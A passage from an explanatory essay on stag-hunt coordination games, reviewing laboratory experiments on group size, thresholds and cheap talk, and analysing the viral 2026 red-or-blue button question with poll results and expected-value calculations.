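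The main objection to the theory is how long the predicted change takes. With 90 hunters who each slip 5% of the time, the chance that 40 of them slip in the same round is less than one in a trillion trillion. At one round per second, the population would keep hunting stag for far longer than the universe has existed. For practical purposes, a group of this size stays where it started.

Glenn Ellison showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that the wait can be much shorter when players stand in a circle and meet only their neighbours. Suppose the 90 hunters stand in such a circle, all hunting stag, and two neighbours slip to hare. The hunter on either side of the pair now has one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare. Stag is worth an average of 4.5 to him and hare is worth 5, so he switches, and the next person along does the same a round later. The whole circle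 is hunting hare after 44 rounds. With a slip rate of 5%, some pair of neighbours will slip together about once every five rounds. The action that spreads is always the risk-dominant one, so if a hare were worth only 4, a pair of stag hunters could convert a circle of hare hunters just as quickly.

The outcome also depends on how people learn. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* finds that players who copy those who have done well reach cooperation more often than players who form their own beliefs about what others will do. In *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), two simulated players who don't know the payoffs reach the better outcome when they learn slowly and are prone to mistakes. A prediction that assumes one way of learning may therefore fail for people who learn differently.

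### Pairs in the laboratory

In the standard experiment, students sit at separate computers, play a stag hunt for money with a new partner each round, and cannot send messages. An early study by Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) used a game with a required confidence of 80%. Hare was risk-dominant, and the players overwhelmingly chose it. Later studies gave mixed results.

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled the raw data from eight such experiments, with 970 participants in 90 sessions. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicted behaviour reliably. In the two games where stag was risk-dominant, more than 90% of players were hunting it by the eighth round. Where hare was risk-dominant, some sessions ended with nobody hunting stag and others with everybody hunting it. The level of required confidence was a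 better predictor. The lower it was, the more people hunted stag, and the relationship grew stronger as players gained experience.

They then ran their own experiment, in which students played sixteen different stag hunts at once for fifteen rounds. In the game closest to the running example, which had a required confidence of about 55%, 56% of players hunted stag in the first round but only 36% did in the last. When a game with a required confidence of 62% was one of the sixteen, only 20% of players were still hunting stag at the end, but students who played that game on its own reached high rates of stag hunting. To test whether complexity caused this gap, Dal Bó and colleagues gave players of single games five options instead of two, which made little difference. They also paid some players in lottery tickets, which should remove the effect of a dislike of risk, and behaviour hardly changed.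 Players seem to avoid hunting stag because they doubt the other player rather than because they are generally reluctant to gamble.

Two games can have the same required confidence and still differ in how much a player loses by choosing wrongly. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck compared three such games in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001). Eight groups of eight students played each game, meeting in random pairs for 75 rounds. In all three games, hunting stag together paid 45, hunting stag alone paid 0, and the required confidence was 80%. Only the payoffs for hunting hare varied.

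| Hare when the other hunts stag | Hare when both hunt hare | Average cost of choosing stag at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 35 | 40 | 15 |

The larger the cost of a wrong choice, the faster groups settled on one option and the more likely that option was to be hare. In the pooled data of Dal Bó and colleagues, the share hunting stag fell between the first and eighth rounds from 70% to 55% in the middle game, and from 53% to 31% in the game with the highest cost. Chance also played a large part. By the eighth round of the middle game, 13% of one group and 88% of another were hunting stag under the same rules.

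### When the group needs everyone

The best-known experiment on larger groups is the minimum-effort game, which John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each member of a group of 14 to 16 students chose an effort level from 1 to 7. The payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

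Each member earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A member who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, so the game is like a series of stag hunts that each need the whole group.

In the first round, 31% of the 107 players chose an effort of 7 and only 2% chose 1. But a single low choice reduced the whole group's payoff, and players responded by lowering their own effort. By the tenth round, 72% were choosing 1, and the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups. When some of the students later played in fixed pairs, 12 of the 14 pairs reached 7.

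The global-game rule fits this contrast fairly well. Raising your effort by one step costs 10 cents and gains 20 cents if everyone else is at least as high, so you need to be 50% confident that they are. Under the rule, the marginal player's chance of this is 50% in a pair, which is borderline, and about 7% in a group of 15. The pairs also had the advantage of meeting repeatedly, so one player could choose a high effort for a few rounds to encourage the other. When Van Huyck and colleagues changed the partners every round, the pairs did not settle on 7 in the same way.

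Roberto Weber asked how large organisations ever succeed if large groups in the laboratory always fail. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), he started with pairs playing a minimum-effort game and gradually added people who had seen the group's earlier play, until there were 12 members. Some of these groups kept up high effort at full size, although others slipped back. Groups that began with 12 members fell to low effort, as in the earlier experiment. Groups that grew gradually also did badly if the newcomers had not seen the group's history. A record of success gives each player a reason to expect the others to choose high effort, and everyone knows that the others have seen the same record.

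### When part of the group is enough

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also tested a game based on the group's median choice in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991). Students in groups of nine each chose a number from 1 to 7. A student's payoff rose with the group's median and fell with the distance between the median and the student's own choice. In the main version, each student again earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Each group's median was 4 or 5 in the first round and stayed the same for all ten rounds.

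A single player cannot move the median by choosing a very low or very high number. These groups therefore avoided the collapse seen in the minimum-effort game, but they never reached the best outcome. The game also differs from a majority stag hunt because it penalised anyone who chose a number above the median, while a stag hunter loses nothing if more people turn up than the hunt needs.

In *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001) tested the theory of global games more directly, with 25 sessions of 15 students each. The students chose between a safe payment (20 or 50) and a risky option that paid *Y*, between 10 and 90, if enough of them chose it, and nothing otherwise. The higher *Y* was, the fewer students had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In about half the sessions everyone saw *Y* exactly, and in the rest each student saw a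 private estimate that could be off by up to 10.

Nearly all the students soon began choosing the risky option only when *Y* was above a cut-off. The table compares the average cut-off for success with the theories' predictions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to how many people the risky option needed at a given *Y*.

| Safe payment and difficulty | Payoff dominance | Global-game rule | Observed, everyone saw *Y* | Observed, private estimates |
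|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, easy | 20 | 33 | 27 | 29 |
| 20, hard | 20 | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| 50, easy | 50 | 60 | 52 | 53 |
| 50, hard | 50 | 64 | 53 | 55 |

The cut-offs moved in the direction the global-game rule predicts but were mostly lower than predicted, so students took the risk more often than the theory predicts. When the safe payment was 50, students came close to the best possible outcome.

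Heinemann and colleagues also found no sign that groups with exact shared knowledge of *Y* were less predictable, as they should be if that knowledge brings back several equilibria. Among these groups, a single value of *Y* cleanly separated failures from successes in 24 of 26 cases, compared with 9 of 24 for groups with private estimates, whose errors were bound to blur the line somewhat. Public information also made people slightly more willing to take the risk. Several outcomes are possible with public information, as the theory predicts, but people still settled on one of them without much trouble.

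The same three economists came closer to the running example in a second experiment, *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (2004). They offered groups of four, seven or ten people a choice between a safe amount and a payment of €15 that depended on enough of the group choosing it. Participants made each choice once and learned nothing about the results until the end, so the data show what people do before they have any experience of each other. From these choices, Heinemann and colleagues calculated how often a randomly drawn group would succeed. These are the results for groups of seven when the safe amount was €7.50, which makes the required confidence 50%:

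| People needed out of 7 | Marginal player's chance under the rule | Success among Frankfurt students | Success among Barcelona students | Success at a Mensa meeting in Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 43% | 13% | 83% | 68% |
| 7 | 14% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

A group of seven will almost certainly succeed when three people are enough and almost certainly fail when all seven must join. In between, the outcome depends heavily on who is playing. The Frankfurt students behaved as the rule predicts, but the other two groups usually succeeded where the rule predicts failure. The Barcelona figures come from only 28 students, and most of the people in Cologne were members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, so neither group is typical. The Mensa members may also have trusted each other more than strangers would, because some had met before.

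The participants underestimated how much the threshold matters. Heinemann and colleagues estimated participants' perceived chance of success by comparing their choices in the game with how they valued a lottery. Most people underestimated the chance of success when the group needed only a third of the others, and overestimated it when the group needed two thirds or all of them. Someone who designs a joint effort by intuition is therefore likely to require too many participants. Heinemann and colleagues also found that the global-game rule was good advice for most individuals because it was close to the best response to how the others actually played, although many did not follow it.

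Kim, Min and Wooders (2024), in *Viable Nash Equilibria*, ran a similar test online with 150 people in groups of 10 or 20. Joining paid €8 if enough others joined too, and nothing otherwise. Staying out gave a 50% chance of winning €8, or 75% in some sessions. Again, nobody learned the results between rounds. The table gives the share who joined in groups of 20.

| People needed out of 20 | Marginal player's chance under the rule | Joined when staying out won 50% of the time | Joined when staying out won 75% of the time |
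|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| 9 | 60% | 90% | 82% |
| 13 | 40% | 72% | 50% |
| 17 | 20% | 43% | 29% |

The rule predicts that people will join only if the marginal player's chance is above 50% in the third column, or above 75% in the fourth. In both columns, many people still joined one step past that point. When 13 had to join and staying out won half the time, an average of just over 14 did, so joining was worthwhile. But when 17 had to join, only about 9 did, and all of them would have done better to stay out. These rates may be somewhat high because joining was preselected on the screen in each round, so a person who was unsure or not paying attention would have joined by clicking to continue.

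A majority of 20 is 11, which falls between the second and third rows. In those rows, most people joined if the safe option was not too attractive. Kim and colleagues also found that group size itself made little difference. In groups of 10 with thresholds about half as large, 97%, 93%, 70% and 37% of people joined, much the same as in the third column.

Group size seems to matter once people have some experience of playing together. Two experiments studied this using bank runs, where leaving your money in the bank is the stag and withdrawing it is the hare. *Coordination Failure in Experimental Banks of Different Sizes* compares banks with five, seven and ten depositors. About 40% of people withdrew at the start whatever the bank's size, but the larger banks then drifted towards a run, while the smallest showed no clear pattern. *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale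 Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2020) compares groups of ten with much larger ones. When leaving money in the bank was risky enough, the groups of ten had varied outcomes, but the larger groups always ended in a run. Most laboratory evidence on thresholds comes from groups of 20 or fewer, so it may make coordination look easier than it would be for hundreds of people who cannot talk.

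## Should you press the red button or the blue one?

In April 2026, Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, posted a question on X that went viral. In his scenario, everyone in the world must privately press a red or a blue button, without talking to each other. If more than 50% press blue, everyone survives. If less than 50% do, only those who pressed red survive. Pressing blue is the risky act, unlike voting in the games discussed later, where the vote comes before anyone acts.

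### The polls

Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question* traces the problem to a Reddit poll of April 2023. An X user called lisatomic5 posted a version with pills that August, crediting it to a 12-year-old, and blue won every time.

| Poll | Answers | Blue | Red | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, April 2023 | about 3,700 | 70% | 30% | – |
| lisatomic5 on X, August 2023 | 68,774 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
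| Tim Urban on X, April 2026 | over 95,500 | 57.9% | 42.1% | – |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 562 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| YouGov, May 2026, other colours | 550 | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The respondents to the first three polls were self-selected, so their answers are weak evidence of how the world as a whole would choose. The last two rows come from YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026). The polling company drew its sample from a panel of volunteers and weighted it to resemble adult US citizens. Half the respondents got Urban's question, and the other half got the same question with yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red.

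Changing the colours hardly affected the total, but it seemed to affect partisans, for whom blue means Democrat and red means Republican. With the original colours, 77% of Harris voters and 52% of Trump voters chose blue. With the new ones, 70% of Harris voters and 64% of Trump voters chose yellow. Each group had only about 200 people, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

Pressing an imaginary button has no consequences, but Pirate Wires' *The internet is divided* (2026) describes one test with something at stake. Aella, a well-known X user with a small social media site called Glosso, had a random tenth of its users choose a button. If fewer than half chose blue, those who did would permanently lose their accounts. The result was much the same as Urban's, though losing an account is far less serious than dying.

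### If you care only about surviving

Red is the safe choice for a purely selfish player. If the others produce a blue majority without you, you live whichever button you press. If they fall short by more than one vote, you live by pressing red and die by pressing blue. If they fall short by exactly one vote, pressing blue saves everyone, but you would also live by pressing red. Red is therefore never worse for you and sometimes better, which game theorists call weak dominance.

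In a stag hunt, each hunter gets more from a successful joint hunt than from catching a hare alone. In the button problem, everyone lives whether all press blue or all press red. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a selfish player gets 1 from pressing red and also 1 from pressing blue if blue succeeds, so they would need to be 100% confident of blue's success to be willing to press it.

Steven Conway writes in Open Forum's *Them or us?* (2026) that self-interest leads to red and that this is "the Nash equilibrium", but it is one of many. Everyone pressing blue is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching alone. It is a weaker one, because nobody loses by switching alone either.

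### If some people are sure to press blue

Urban later added that even toddlers would have to choose without help. Suppose a tenth of the world's eight billion people press at random. Their votes split evenly, so blue still needs a majority of everyone else. But about 400 million of them will press blue, so it is no longer possible for everyone to press red, and those 400 million people will die if all the others do.

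*Red vs blue*, a parable on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how the number of people pressing blue could grow. In a feuding clan, some hotheads are certain to march against the enemy. If they march alone, they will die, but if more than half the clan marches, the enemy will flee and nobody will die. One woman will march because she has lost her husband and child, her brother will march because he loves her, and others may march for his sake. Nobody can count the marchers in advance, so each person has to guess what the rest will do, knowing that they are guessing too.

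Now the game looks much more like a stag hunt. Take five people, one of them a toddler who will press blue. You value your own life at 1 and each other person's at *a*. If at least two of the four adults press blue, everyone lives and you get 1 + 4*a*. If all four press red, the toddler dies and you get 1 + 3*a*. If you are the only adult who presses blue, you and the toddler die and you get 3*a*. As in a stag hunt, joint success is best, safety comes next, and taking the risk alone is worst.

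The remaining difference is that someone who presses red while blue wins does as well as the people who pressed blue. This table shows what you gain by pressing blue instead of red in a group of five:

| Others who press blue | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You care only about yourself | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You value each other life at *a* | −1 | −1 | +2*a* | 0 | 0 |

A selfish player's gain from pressing blue is never positive. For a player who cares about others, the gain goes from negative to positive once, as in Peña and Nöldeke's definition of a stag hunt, and then drops to zero. The benefit is shared, but there is less temptation to free ride than in the shared hunt, because pressing blue is safe if blue wins and nobody gains by switching to red. If blue has just enough votes to win, a player who switches kills everyone else who pressed blue.

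### How much do you have to care?

Your vote can save other people only if it is pivotal. Let the number of people be odd, so that there are no ties, and call half the number of other people *m*. You are pivotal if exactly *m* others press blue, and you then save all *m* of them. You die by pressing blue if fewer than *m* others do. Blue is therefore better when

a × m × P(exactly m others press blue) > P(fewer than m others press blue).

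Suppose you have no idea what people will do, so you treat every possible number of blue votes as equally likely. With eight billion people, your chance of being pivotal is one in eight billion. A pivotal vote would save four billion people, so pressing blue saves half a life on average. It also has a one-half chance of killing you. The expected gain and loss are equal when *a* is 1, meaning you value a stranger's life as much as your own.

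Under this forecast, the result is the same for any threshold. If blue needed 80% of the votes, it would fail 80% of the time, but a pivotal vote would save 80% of the population.

Most people would have some idea of how the vote might go. For a large population, a bell-shaped forecast turns the condition into

a × ½ × (height of the forecast curve at a 50% blue share) > P(blue share below 50%).

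Population size cancels out because a larger population makes a pivotal vote less likely but increases the number of people it would save by the same factor.

Say you expect 60% to press blue, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A share of 50% is two standard deviations below your forecast, where the curve's height is about 1.08. Pressing blue saves 0.54 other people on average, and the chance that blue fails is about 2.3%. Blue is better if *a* is above about 0.04, which is 0.023 divided by 0.54.

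| Expected blue share | Standard deviation | Chance that blue fails | Others saved on average by your blue vote | Lowest *a* for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 points | 0.003% | 0.0013 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 5 points | 2.3% | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 5 points | 50% | 4.0 | 0.13 |
| 55% | 15 points | 37% | 1.3 | 0.29 |
| Every share equally likely | – | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 40% | 5 points | 98% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
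| 30% | 5 points | almost 100% | 0.0013 | about 750 |

When *a* is below 1, it is also the largest risk of death you would accept to save one stranger for certain. With a forecast of 60%, blue is the better choice for anyone who would accept a 1-in-24 risk. With a forecast of 40%, you would have to value a stranger's life at nearly twice your own to prefer blue. At 30%, hardly anyone should press blue, however kind they are. The fourth row may be the most reasonable reading of the polls, since answers to a hypothetical question are an unreliable guide to what frightened people would do.

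The program in the forum thread *To blue or not to blue?* covers a different case, in which people decide independently and you know each one's chance of pressing blue. The thread sets *a* at 1. If each person's chance is 40%, blue is the better choice by the program's formula in groups of up to about 60 people, and red is better in larger ones, because the outcome of a large vote is then almost certain. A real voter would be unsure mainly about how people in general would react, and that doubt does not shrink as the group grows.

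### The case for red

The dominance argument is sound for a selfish player. Agarwal (2026) argues in *Red Button, Blue Button* that it is still valid if you value other people's lives above your own, because a tie among the others is unlikely enough for red to remain better on most forecasts. This conflicts with the table, where blue is better on several ordinary forecasts even for someone who values a stranger's life at less than a third of their own.

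A related argument is that one vote among billions makes no difference. *Pressing the Button* (Kreuder, 2026) calls it a near statistical impossibility that your press will matter, but adds that the number of lives at stake may make up for that. The number of lives does make up for it if you count every life equally and take tiny probabilities at face value. Someone whose concern for others levels off after the first million deaths, or who ignores any chance as small as one in eight billion, should press red under nearly every forecast of the vote. I expect much of the disagreement between thoughtful people is about these two assumptions.

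Nobody would die if everyone pressed red, but some toddlers will press blue, and they will die if blue falls short of a majority. That doesn't mean you should press blue too. If you are confident that nearly everyone else will press red, your blue vote adds one more death and saves nobody.

Pirate Wires also describes a duty to stay alive for the people closest to you. That duty does count against pressing blue, and it means giving your own life more weight in the calculation. If including your family's grief makes your death twice as bad, every figure in the last column doubles. At a forecast of 60%, the doubled figure is still only 0.08.

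### The case for blue

Only concern for the billions of strangers who may press blue can justify the risk of pressing it yourself. Many people say they would press blue because their family might, but that is a poor reason. Suppose you care about your mother as much as yourself, know that she will press blue, and care about nobody else. If every possible share of blue presses is equally likely, pressing blue gives you a one-in-eight-billion chance of saving her and a one-half chance of dying. To justify that risk, you would have to value her life at four billion times your own.

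Agarwal mentions a better argument, that everyone is saved if just over half of voters press blue, whereas saving everyone with red requires all of them to press it. This would be close to decisive for someone who could advise the whole world beforehand. A single voter cannot choose for the world, so the argument matters to them only as a reason to expect other people to press blue.

Some people reply that they are in effect choosing for others too, because people who think as they do will reach the same answer. Decision theorists disagree about whether you may count this as a consequence of your choice. Suppose you may, and that a million people will press whatever you press. Your choice is then a million times more likely to be decisive, but if you press blue and blue fails, a million people die instead of one. Nearly all the lives at stake either way are now other people's, so your own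 *a* hardly matters unless it is close to zero. Blue is better whenever the figure in the last column is below 1. The argument can therefore give a fairly selfish person a reason to press blue when the forecast is 55%, but not when it is 40%.

Agarwal also lists reasons to dread life after a red victory. The survivors might be less cooperative on average, and society might break down after losing so many members. If such a life would be worth only half as much to you, you lose less by pressing blue, and the required *a* halves. If you also count the same loss for every other survivor, *a* falls to a third of its original value, which with a forecast of 40% means from 1.8 to 0.6.

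Kreuder considers whether pressing blue is a duty, like wading into a pond to save a drowning child even though it will ruin your shoes, an example made famous by the philosopher Peter Singer. If 60% of people are forecast to press blue, pressing it carries a 2.3% chance of death. That is a far greater sacrifice than a pair of shoes, but within the range of risks that people admire others for taking. If the forecast is 40%, pressing blue means almost certain death. The same choice can therefore be brave in one population and foolhardy in another, which makes it hard to judge a person's character from the colour alone.

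### Same payoffs, different answers

Pirate Wires rewords the problem so that pressing red does nothing to you, while pressing blue kills you unless more than half of people also press it. With this wording, blue sounds like a pointless gamble. Another variant replaces the blue button with a human-sized blender, which is harmless only if more than half of people climb in.

Other wordings favour blue. In a comment on *Ten variations on red pill blue pill*, a mad scientist kidnaps everyone and holds a secret ballot with two options, "RELEASE EVERYONE" (blue) and "KILL SOME PEOPLE" (red). If red wins, he kills everyone who voted blue.

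Your answer can reasonably change with the wording even though the payoffs don't, because the right answer depends on what other people will do, and they are reading the same words. If you expect 60% to press a blue button but only 30% to climb into a blender, the required *a* rises from 0.04 to about 750, so you can sensibly press the button and stay out of the blender even if you know they are the same game. We don't know whether wording changes people's choices that much, because none of the polls in the first table tried anything as stark as a blender.

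## Does talking beforehand help?

Suppose one hunter tells the other the evening before, "I will hunt stag." Economists call this cheap talk because the message doesn't itself change anyone's payoff and binds nobody. The listener can ignore it. If she does, the speaker has no reason to choose his words carefully, which justifies her in ignoring them. The two hunters can therefore talk and still both hunt hare the next day. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call this a "babbling" equilibrium and think it absurd for people who share a language. Real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

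### When to believe a promise

Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that a listener should believe a promise if being believed gives the speaker a reason to keep it. "I will hunt stag" passes this test. If the listener believes it, she will hunt stag, and the speaker then gets 9 by joining her but only 5 by hunting hare. A promise to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma fails it, because the speaker gains by defecting whether or not the listener believes him.

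The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that this test is too weak. He used a stag hunt with these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **You hunt hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hare hunter gets 8 if his partner hunts stag, because he then has the hares to himself, and 7 if they both hunt hares. He would therefore like his partner to hunt stag even if he doesn't intend to do so himself. This gives everyone a reason to say "I will hunt stag", so the listener learns nothing from it.

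In the running example, a hare is worth 5 whatever the other hunter does, so a hare hunter neither gains nor loses by lying about his plan. Even a slight preference for honesty would therefore make his message informative. If hare hunters helped each other, he would lose by persuading his partner to hunt stag, so his partner would have good reason to believe him.

The two games also differ in how many hare hunters can lie before hunting stag becomes too risky. Suppose half of all hunters intend to hunt stag and say so. If a share *l* of the others say it too, the chance that a speaker means it is 1/(1 + *l*). In the running example, this stays above the required 5/9 as long as fewer than 80% of the hare hunters lie. In Aumann's game, it falls below the required 7/8 if more than one in seven lie, and all of them have a reason to.

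Farrell answered that whether talk helps depends on when the speaker makes up his mind. If he has already settled on hare, Aumann is right. If he speaks first and decides afterwards, he may expect the listener to believe him, and then his best choice is to keep his word. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but still suspect that talk would help a good deal. Aumann's argument changed Harsanyi's mind about putting payoff dominance first.

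The objection also applies to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Skyrms's example, a constant defector earns 7 against a trigger player and 5 against another defector, so he too wants to persuade his partner to cooperate. Farrell and Rabin describe two firms in this position, each urging the other to restrict output. They point out that competition law discourages rivals from discussing prices, which would make little sense if such talk never worked.

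In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling explain how talking beforehand could help players coordinate even with Aumann's payoffs. They assume that people reason only a few steps ahead and tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying.

1. The simplest player chooses at random and honestly announces the choice.
2. A player who expects to meet someone like that believes what she hears. When it is her turn to speak, she expects her partner to ignore her, so she plays safe and says so.
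3. A player who expects to meet that believer knows that his words will count. He announces stag and hunts it, because 9 is better than the 8 he would get by deceiving her.

In this account, people announce stag because they expect the listener to believe them, and that expectation also gives them a reason to keep their word.

### Pairs who exchange messages

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested the effect of messages in a game where hunting hare always earned 800 points and hunting stag together earned 1,000. Players met a series of partners over 22 rounds. In the last 11 rounds, no pair hunted stag together without messages, but 53% of pairs did when one player could announce a choice, and 90% did when both made announcements at the same time.

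Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, interprets this as reassurance, which works best when both players give it. But when players want different things, letting both speak can make coordination harder. In "battle of the sexes", a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. Players ended up in the same place 95% of the time when one player made an announcement, but only 55% of the time when both did at once.

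In Cooper and colleagues' game, as in the running example, a hare hunter had nothing to gain by lying. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared this game with one of Aumann's type, in which a hare hunter could gain by lying because a hare paid 900 if the other player hunted stag and 700 if both hunted hare. In the sessions with messages, students in Manchester made simultaneous announcements before each of ten rounds, always with a new partner. More than 80% of announcements were for stag in both games. When both players announced stag, they both hunted it 137 times out of 148 in Cooper's game, but only 32 times out of 130 in the Aumann-type game.

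Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which hare hunters did better together than alone, so a player hunting hare would lose by tricking a partner into hunting stag. Pairs who agreed on stag usually kept to it, but players announced stag only about half the time, and the group settled on hare. A joint hare hunt paid 900 in this game and a joint stag hunt paid 1,000, so many players seem to have used their messages to secure the safer outcome.

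Charness (2000), *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got very different results in Barcelona. In the main part of the study, one member of each pair sent the other a written note before both chose. All three versions of the game gave hare hunters a reason to lie, and one used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. Pairs hunted stag together 86% of the time, compared with 16% without notes.

| Experiment | Does a hare hunter gain by lying? | No messages | One player announces | Both announce |
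|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, same payoffs | No | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's type | Yes | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Charness, Aumann's type | Yes | 16% | 86% | – |

Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by making some senders choose before they wrote their notes. Joint stag hunting fell to 38%. Two of the six groups hunted stag almost throughout, two soon settled on hare, and two remained mixed. In a separate prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about a tenth of them did. So the notes in the stag hunt must have done more than make students feel bound by a written promise.

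The payoffs cannot explain the gap between Barcelona and Manchester, because 84% of pairs hunted stag together when Charness repeated Clark and colleagues' Aumann-type game with one-way notes. The remaining possible explanations are the number of speakers, the use of paper instead of computers, and differences between the students. The number of speakers has some support, since Ellingsen and Östling cite a later stag hunt in which 52% of pairs succeeded with one speaker and 34% with two. Charness suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret when each player has a reason to lie, but thinks there is too little evidence to be sure.

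The Barcelona data do support Aumann's view of the liar's motives. When Charness repeated Cooper and colleagues' game, 20 of the 23 senders who hunted hare had said they would. In his repeat of Clark and colleagues' game, where hare hunters could gain by lying, all 13 senders who hunted hare had announced stag. Believing the message was still a good bet, because only 13 senders in 120 pairings lied this way.

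### Messages in larger groups

In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) added messages to the minimum-effort and median games described earlier. Groups of nine students chose a number from 1 to 7 in each of eight rounds. In the sessions with messages, each student first announced a number, and everyone saw how many people had announced each one. The table shows how many groups ended with a majority choosing 7, the best number if everyone chooses it.

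| Game | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

In the minimum game, one low choice reduces everyone's pay, so a majority is not enough and earnings are a better measure of success. Students earned an average of about $7.60 with messages and $4.40 without, out of a possible $10.40. One group with messages earned the full amount. Another fell to the lowest level and earned only $3.90, less than any group without messages. In the two groups that failed, many students announced 7 and then chose a lower number.

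In the first round of the minimum game, about 80% of students chose 7 with or without messages. The messages therefore helped mainly by preventing the usual fall in choices in later rounds. In the median game, messages already helped in the first round, raising the share choosing 7 from 29% to 54%.

Ellingsen and Östling quote a review of such experiments by Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber, who conclude that large groups succeed only if every member sends a message and everyone sees all of them. This makes sense when the group needs everyone. In a five-person hunt that needs all five, even if three others make convincing promises, hunting stag is worthwhile only if you are at least 56% sure that the fourth, who has said nothing, will join. If three hunters are enough, you need only two convincing promises.

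### Giving something up, or going first

A hunter can make his promise to hunt stag more believable by publicly giving something up first. Suppose that in Aumann's game he throws away something worth 1.5 before the hunt, in view of his partner. If he then hunts hare, he gets at most 8 − 1.5 = 6.5, less than the 7 he could have guaranteed by keeping his property and hunting hare. If he hunts stag and his partner joins him, he gets 9 − 1.5 = 7.5, so the sacrifice makes sense only if he intends to hunt stag.

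Any sacrifice between 1 and 2 would work. With a smaller one, a liar might still gain, and with a larger one, even a successful stag hunter would end up with less than 7. In the running example, a liar has nothing to gain, so even a tiny sacrifice is enough. But the signal always reduces the benefit of cooperation, and it works only if the partner follows the reasoning.

In a book chapter also called *Cheap Talk*, Skyrms credits the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi with the general idea of signals that are too hard to fake. For example, an antelope that leaps high into the air may be showing that it is fast enough to escape. But a hunter has to signal what he intends to do rather than what he is able to do.

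John Van Huyck and colleagues (1993) tested the idea by auctioning the right to play the median game. Suppose a place costs $1.25. The game pays each player $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 but $1.20 if everyone chooses 6, so a sensible person would buy a place only if they expected the others to choose 7. Groups with an auction moved towards the best outcome, which groups without one never reached. The auction may also have selected the most optimistic players. Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer (1996) avoided this by charging everyone a fee, and choices rose again, but only when everyone knew the others had paid it too.

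Moving first in public is even more convincing. It is enough to secure cooperation between two hunters, even with Aumann's payoffs. In the five-person hunt that needs everyone, the confidence you need in each person who has yet to move falls from 86% at the start to 75% once two others have committed, and to 56% once three have. The first to move takes the greatest risk, since he needs all four others to follow.

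Seeing a partner's past behaviour can also help. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, John Duffy and Nick Feltovich let some players hear a message and others see what their partner had done in the previous round. Both groups cooperated more and coordinated better than players who got no information. Whether messages or observation helped more depended on the game.

### When a message might get lost

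People can all know something without knowing that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each arrive at class knowing the teacher will be late. If one says so aloud, it becomes common knowledge, because they all hear it and see each other hear it.

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows how much this difference can matter. Here is the running example with the names and odds from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. On 49% of mornings there is a stag in the valley. On the others there is none, and anyone who hunts stag gets 0. Only Lizzi can see the valley. If there is a stag, her computer sends a message to Joanna's, which automatically sends a confirmation. Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the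 exchange. Each woman can see how many messages her own computer has sent.

1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, there is no stag, and she hunts hare.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either there is no stag (a 51% chance at the outset) or Lizzi's message got lost (0.49%). Joanna is therefore 99% sure that there is no stag, and hunts hare.
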